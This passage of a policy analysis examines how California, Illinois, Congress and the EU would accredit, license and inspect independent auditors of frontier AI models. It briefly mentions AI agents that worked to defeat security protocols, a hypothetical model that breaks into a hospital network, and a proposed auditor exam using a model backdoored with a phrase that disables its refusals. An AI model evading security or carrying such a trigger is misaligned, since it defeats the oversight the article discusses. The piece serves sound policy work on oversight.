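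An earlier version of SB 813 gave the state a larger role. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The enacted law drops the commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they will help write the rules for the testers who check their employers.

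### The executive order and the new dates

On September 18 Governor Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. His order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, as well as agents that worked to defeat security protocols. The table combines the dates in the two laws with those reported in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

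| Step | Deadline in the law | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish IVO criteria and application rules | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Set up the auditor register | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

California may not have any IVOs in May 2027, because the agency must review applications after it publishes the criteria. The register should open one month before the first Illinois audits can begin. Developers in Illinois could use it to find possible auditors, although registration in California won't prove that they meet Illinois' requirements.

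### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives developers a small legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An early draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) offered much more, giving a developer whose model was certified a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If that model had broken into a hospital's network and destroyed its records, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the hospital proved otherwise.

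Under the enacted law, the developer can show the court its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never examined how the developer monitors its agents. The hospital might also discover that the auditor recommended a repair the developer postponed. An unfavorable audit could then hurt the developer more than having no audit.

Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but says the clause's exact meaning is unclear. No audit can qualify until the agency has identified a standard. The clause refers to the standard and not to the auditor, so an audit by a registered firm that isn't an IVO might count. If so, a developer that only wants legal protection would have little reason to pay more for an IVO. The dropped presumption would have given developers a stronger reason to use one, but it would also have protected the clients of lenient verifiers.

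### The expert group's recommendations

The executive order also asked whether large developers should have IVOs on site and whether an outsider should verify their safety filings. The resulting report, which Newsom released on November 18, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A tester could hardly verify a model during training without a lasting presence inside the company, so this recommendation could lead to embedded evaluators.

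The group would turn the voluntary IVO designation into a license, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or technical expertise. The group also wants the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

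The group's support for licensing is unsurprising, since one of its four members, Gillian Hadfield, helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers. The idea of assigning verifiers to clients is more notable, because it would limit the competition that licensing proposals usually rely on.

The group also suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. The surcharge would make voluntary audits slightly less attractive but would matter little if audits became compulsory.

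None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which are separate proposals in the same report.

### Illinois, Congress and the EU

Illinois will need auditors before California bans unregistered ones, but its law covers them in much less detail. According to an op-ed by James and Chase Malackowski in The Korea Times, an auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer can't hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest. The act creates no license, register or disciplinary board.

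If that paraphrase is accurate, the competence requirement could mean that the audit team must include safety specialists, or only that the firm must have worked with some before. Under the weaker reading, a firm that had hired a virologist for one project might qualify.

The Malackowskis argue that Illinois needs a formal auditing profession, and they have an interest in the outcome because they run an AI assurance company. They also claim that the law's conflict rule would exclude many evaluation laboratories because of their research relationships with developers. That seems too broad if the rule covers only shared financial interests. A joint research paper isn't a financial interest, although a large gift of computing credits might be.

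Under the FRONTIER Act, only IVOs would need a federal license, so an organization could conduct compliance audits without one. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the Government Accountability Office would also review the market for assessors every year, looking at capacity, barriers to entry and independence.

The newsletter argues that an annual review would reveal a shortage only after it had formed. It proposes that Congress require published waiting times, written reasons when the government rejects an applicant, and a way for developers to take valid evidence with them when they change assessors. Written reasons would be especially useful to small applicants, which don't have the money to keep reapplying without knowing why they failed. Portable evidence would keep a developer from repeating a year of work, but it could also help a developer leave an assessor whose findings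 it dislikes. The new assessor would therefore need to receive the unfavorable findings as well.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside audits are not enough by themselves and wants government review to be compulsory for the most advanced models. His approach would make licensing private testers less important, but the government would have to recruit the specialists itself.

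The EU's Code of Practice calls for an "adequately qualified" evaluator and leaves each signatory to decide who qualifies. The AI Office can question the choice after it receives the Model Report, but by then the developer has usually finished its tests and wants to release the model. A list of recognized evaluators would settle the question earlier.

Under the Code, a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, so a developer that wants to avoid outside testing could benefit from interpreting "adequately qualified" very strictly. The AI Office should ask any developer that claims this exception which candidates it rejected and why.

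### What technical accreditation covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for organizations that test, inspect or certify. National accreditation bodies assess organizations against those standards. AB 1405 relies on this system to some extent by requiring auditors to list any accreditations they hold and the standards they apply.

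ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing and calibration laboratories to show that they have competent staff and suitable equipment, that their methods work for their intended purpose, and that they understand the uncertainty of their results. They must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. Accreditation covers listed tests, so a laboratory accredited for a virology exam would not automatically be accredited for a cyber test.

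These requirements should catch errors like the ones that gave three government institutes different scores for the same model on the same math problems. The accreditation body could also confirm that a laboratory runs a dangerous-capability test, such as a virology exam, consistently, but not that the score predicts real danger. A water laboratory can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody has a model with a known ability to help someone make a weapon.

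ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine products, processes or installations and decide whether they meet requirements. Inspectors may use professional judgment when a requirement is general, so their work resembles a review of a developer's risk report. Accreditation gives some assurance that an inspector is impartial and follows consistent procedures, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question an IVO would face under the FRONTIER Act.

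ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and reviews that a company uses to control its risks. The requirements include what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A certificate shows that the company has a process for managing AI risks. However, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier doesn't have to test a model for dangerous abilities.

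Mondaq expects that under SB 813, developers could reuse some work from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit after checking for gaps. The gaps would be large for catastrophic risk. A certifier might confirm that a developer reviews biological risks every quarter and assigns a manager to each one, but miss that its virology test is too easy, which a specialist would notice.

Accreditation bodies in many countries recognize one another's decisions, an advantage that state registration lacks. A laboratory accredited in London may therefore not have to repeat the process for a client in California. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

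### Standards from the testers themselves

Testers and researchers have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets conditions for a credible evaluation, such as enough time to do the work. It helped readers see that four days with GPT-6 Astra was too little time for SecureBio to do a full evaluation. But meeting these conditions doesn't show that a tester is competent, since an incompetent one could have enough time and still run a bad test.

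The letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September 2026 focuses on independence. The signatories, who include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, urge developers to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. SecureBio's current review at Anthropic would not meet this standard, because Anthropic has to approve publication. The letter can embarrass a developer that ignores it, but it gives nobody the power to disqualify a tester.

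Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system, with accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" to inspect their work. This inspector could pick some completed assessments, read the files, interview the auditors and repeat part of the testing. None of the signed AI laws creates such an inspector. The annual review in the FRONTIER Act would examine the market as a whole, not the quality of each assessment.

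The inspections wouldn't need many people. If eight developers each had one assessment a year the size of Apollo's pilot, the assessments would take 192 person-months. Repeating a fifth of that work, the share that independent colleges repeated in Gujarat, would take about 38 person-months, or just over three full-time staff. At AVERI's cost per employee, they would cost about $1.5 million a year.

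Recruiting staff for the inspector would be harder than funding it. The inspector would need people who could judge a virology test or a study of scheming by AI models, and most of them already work for developers or testers. It would also need the same confidential material as the original tester, so developers would have to trust one more organization with it.

### Two hypothetical applicants

Suppose two organizations want to audit a developer's biological safeguards in 2029. One is a nonprofit with 12 employees, six of whom are biologists or AI specialists with an excellent record of testing models. It has never done a compliance audit and uses free computing credits from the developer. One of its biologists left that developer eight months ago. The other is an accounting firm with thousands of auditors and two newly hired biologists.

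Illinois' clause favors the accounting firm, which already follows generally accepted auditing standards and could cite its new biologists as evidence of technical expertise. The nonprofit knows much more about dangerous biology but would have to learn to run a formal audit or find a partner that can.

Both the nonprofit and the accounting firm could register in California. The nonprofit would have to keep the former employee off the audit if she had worked on the safeguards, and it might have to give up the credits. If it had designed the virology test that the developer uses, it couldn't audit that test. Strong specialists will often have this problem, because developers also want their help. The accounting firm could follow its profession's independence rules.

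An agency choosing IVOs might prefer the nonprofit, since SB 813's criteria emphasize expertise in assessing risk. But the accounting firm could bring in outside specialists, because the law counts both an IVO's employees and people it "otherwise engages."

A regulator could demand audit experience, technical specialists, strong security and no ties to any developer. Suppose 30 organizations apply, half of them meet each requirement, and meeting one requirement makes an organization no more or less likely to meet another. Only about two would meet all four. Those two could charge high prices, and the regulator would hesitate to suspend either. If the regulator accepted anyone who met at least one requirement, about 28 would qualify, and developers could hire the least demanding of them.

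Licensing organizations for specific tasks would avoid part of this dilemma. The nonprofit could run the biological tests while the accounting firm checked the records and signed the overall report. AB 1405 leaves room for such teams because the people assigned to an audit need the necessary skills only as a group. One organization would still have to look for gaps between the two jobs. For example, the nonprofit might test the public model and the accountants might read the minutes of release meetings, while nobody checked who at the company could use a version without safeguards.

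A practical exam would give both applicants a fair chance. The regulator could train a model with a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that turns off its refusals, and see which applicants find it. The regulator would learn more from this than from a 500-word description, though it wouldn't prove that the applicants could find an unfamiliar danger. Each round would need new flaws, or applicants would prepare for the old ones.

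Fees could also affect who applies. California can charge auditors no more than the reasonable cost of running its program. If that cost were $1 million a year and 20 auditors shared it equally, each would pay $50,000. That would be trivial for a large accounting firm but a serious expense for a small nonprofit. A fee based on an auditor's revenue would be easier on small organizations.

### Would a license keep testers strict?

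Scholl objects that developers would choose the most lenient IVO, which could happen even if every license holder were competent. He also thinks the penalties for bad work are too small, noting that the accountants who audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. A firm that earned $5 million a year from a client could treat such a fine as a cost of doing business. Losing its license would hurt much more, but the threat would deter the firm only if it believed the regulator would carry it out.

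Fathom (2026), which has advocated independent verification of AI, argues that the FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers accountable for real-world results. All verifiers would have to meet one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, but could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. That flexibility is valuable because a law that prescribed particular tests in 2026 might require obsolete ones by 2028.

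Catastrophes are too rare, however, to show which verifiers are doing a good job. Suppose careless verification raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each developer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Even if all eight developers had careless verifiers, the regulator would expect only one catastrophe every 25 years, so it would have to judge verifiers by repeating their tests and studying smaller incidents they should have anticipated. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems earlier, but that power wouldn't reveal which verifiers are lenient.

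Scholl also doubts that licensed verifiers could keep AI safety out of politics. Fathom's Andrew Freedman has argued that they could "insulate the facts" from the government's decisions about what to do. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but that hasn't kept them out of politics. Licensing could even add a political risk, because a government that disliked a verifier's findings might refuse to renew its license. A right to appeal would help, and so would giving rejected applicants written reasons, as amuse on X recommends.

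The CDT objects that legal requirements encourage minimal effort. In its guidelines for policymakers, it also warns that evaluating AI models takes experts in subjects as different as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. It wants auditors to examine incentives inside companies too, which might include whether managers earn bonuses for launching on time. No single applicant is likely to have all these skills, so the guidelines support licensing by task. Applicants will concentrate on paperwork if the entry rules mostly reward it.

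A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a later announcement from McNerney's office, said that AB 1405 and SB 813 would be amended to work together, with AB 1405 supplying the register and SB 813 the standards. The plan answers only part of the complaint, because the enacted AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

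Rebecca Bauer-Kahan objects to leaving the checking to companies, saying they can't be expected to grade their own homework. McNerney has called on countries and AI companies to create standards committees, partly to help evaluators do their jobs properly. If registration waited for those standards, Illinois' developers would have even less information when choosing auditors in 2028.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the work. California's laws don't require this, but the agency could make it a condition of becoming an IVO. An applicant might submit one past assessment, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed, for two rival testers to review. Rivals would notice weaknesses that a state official might miss, but they also have a commercial reason to be harsh, so the applicant should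 be able to reply.
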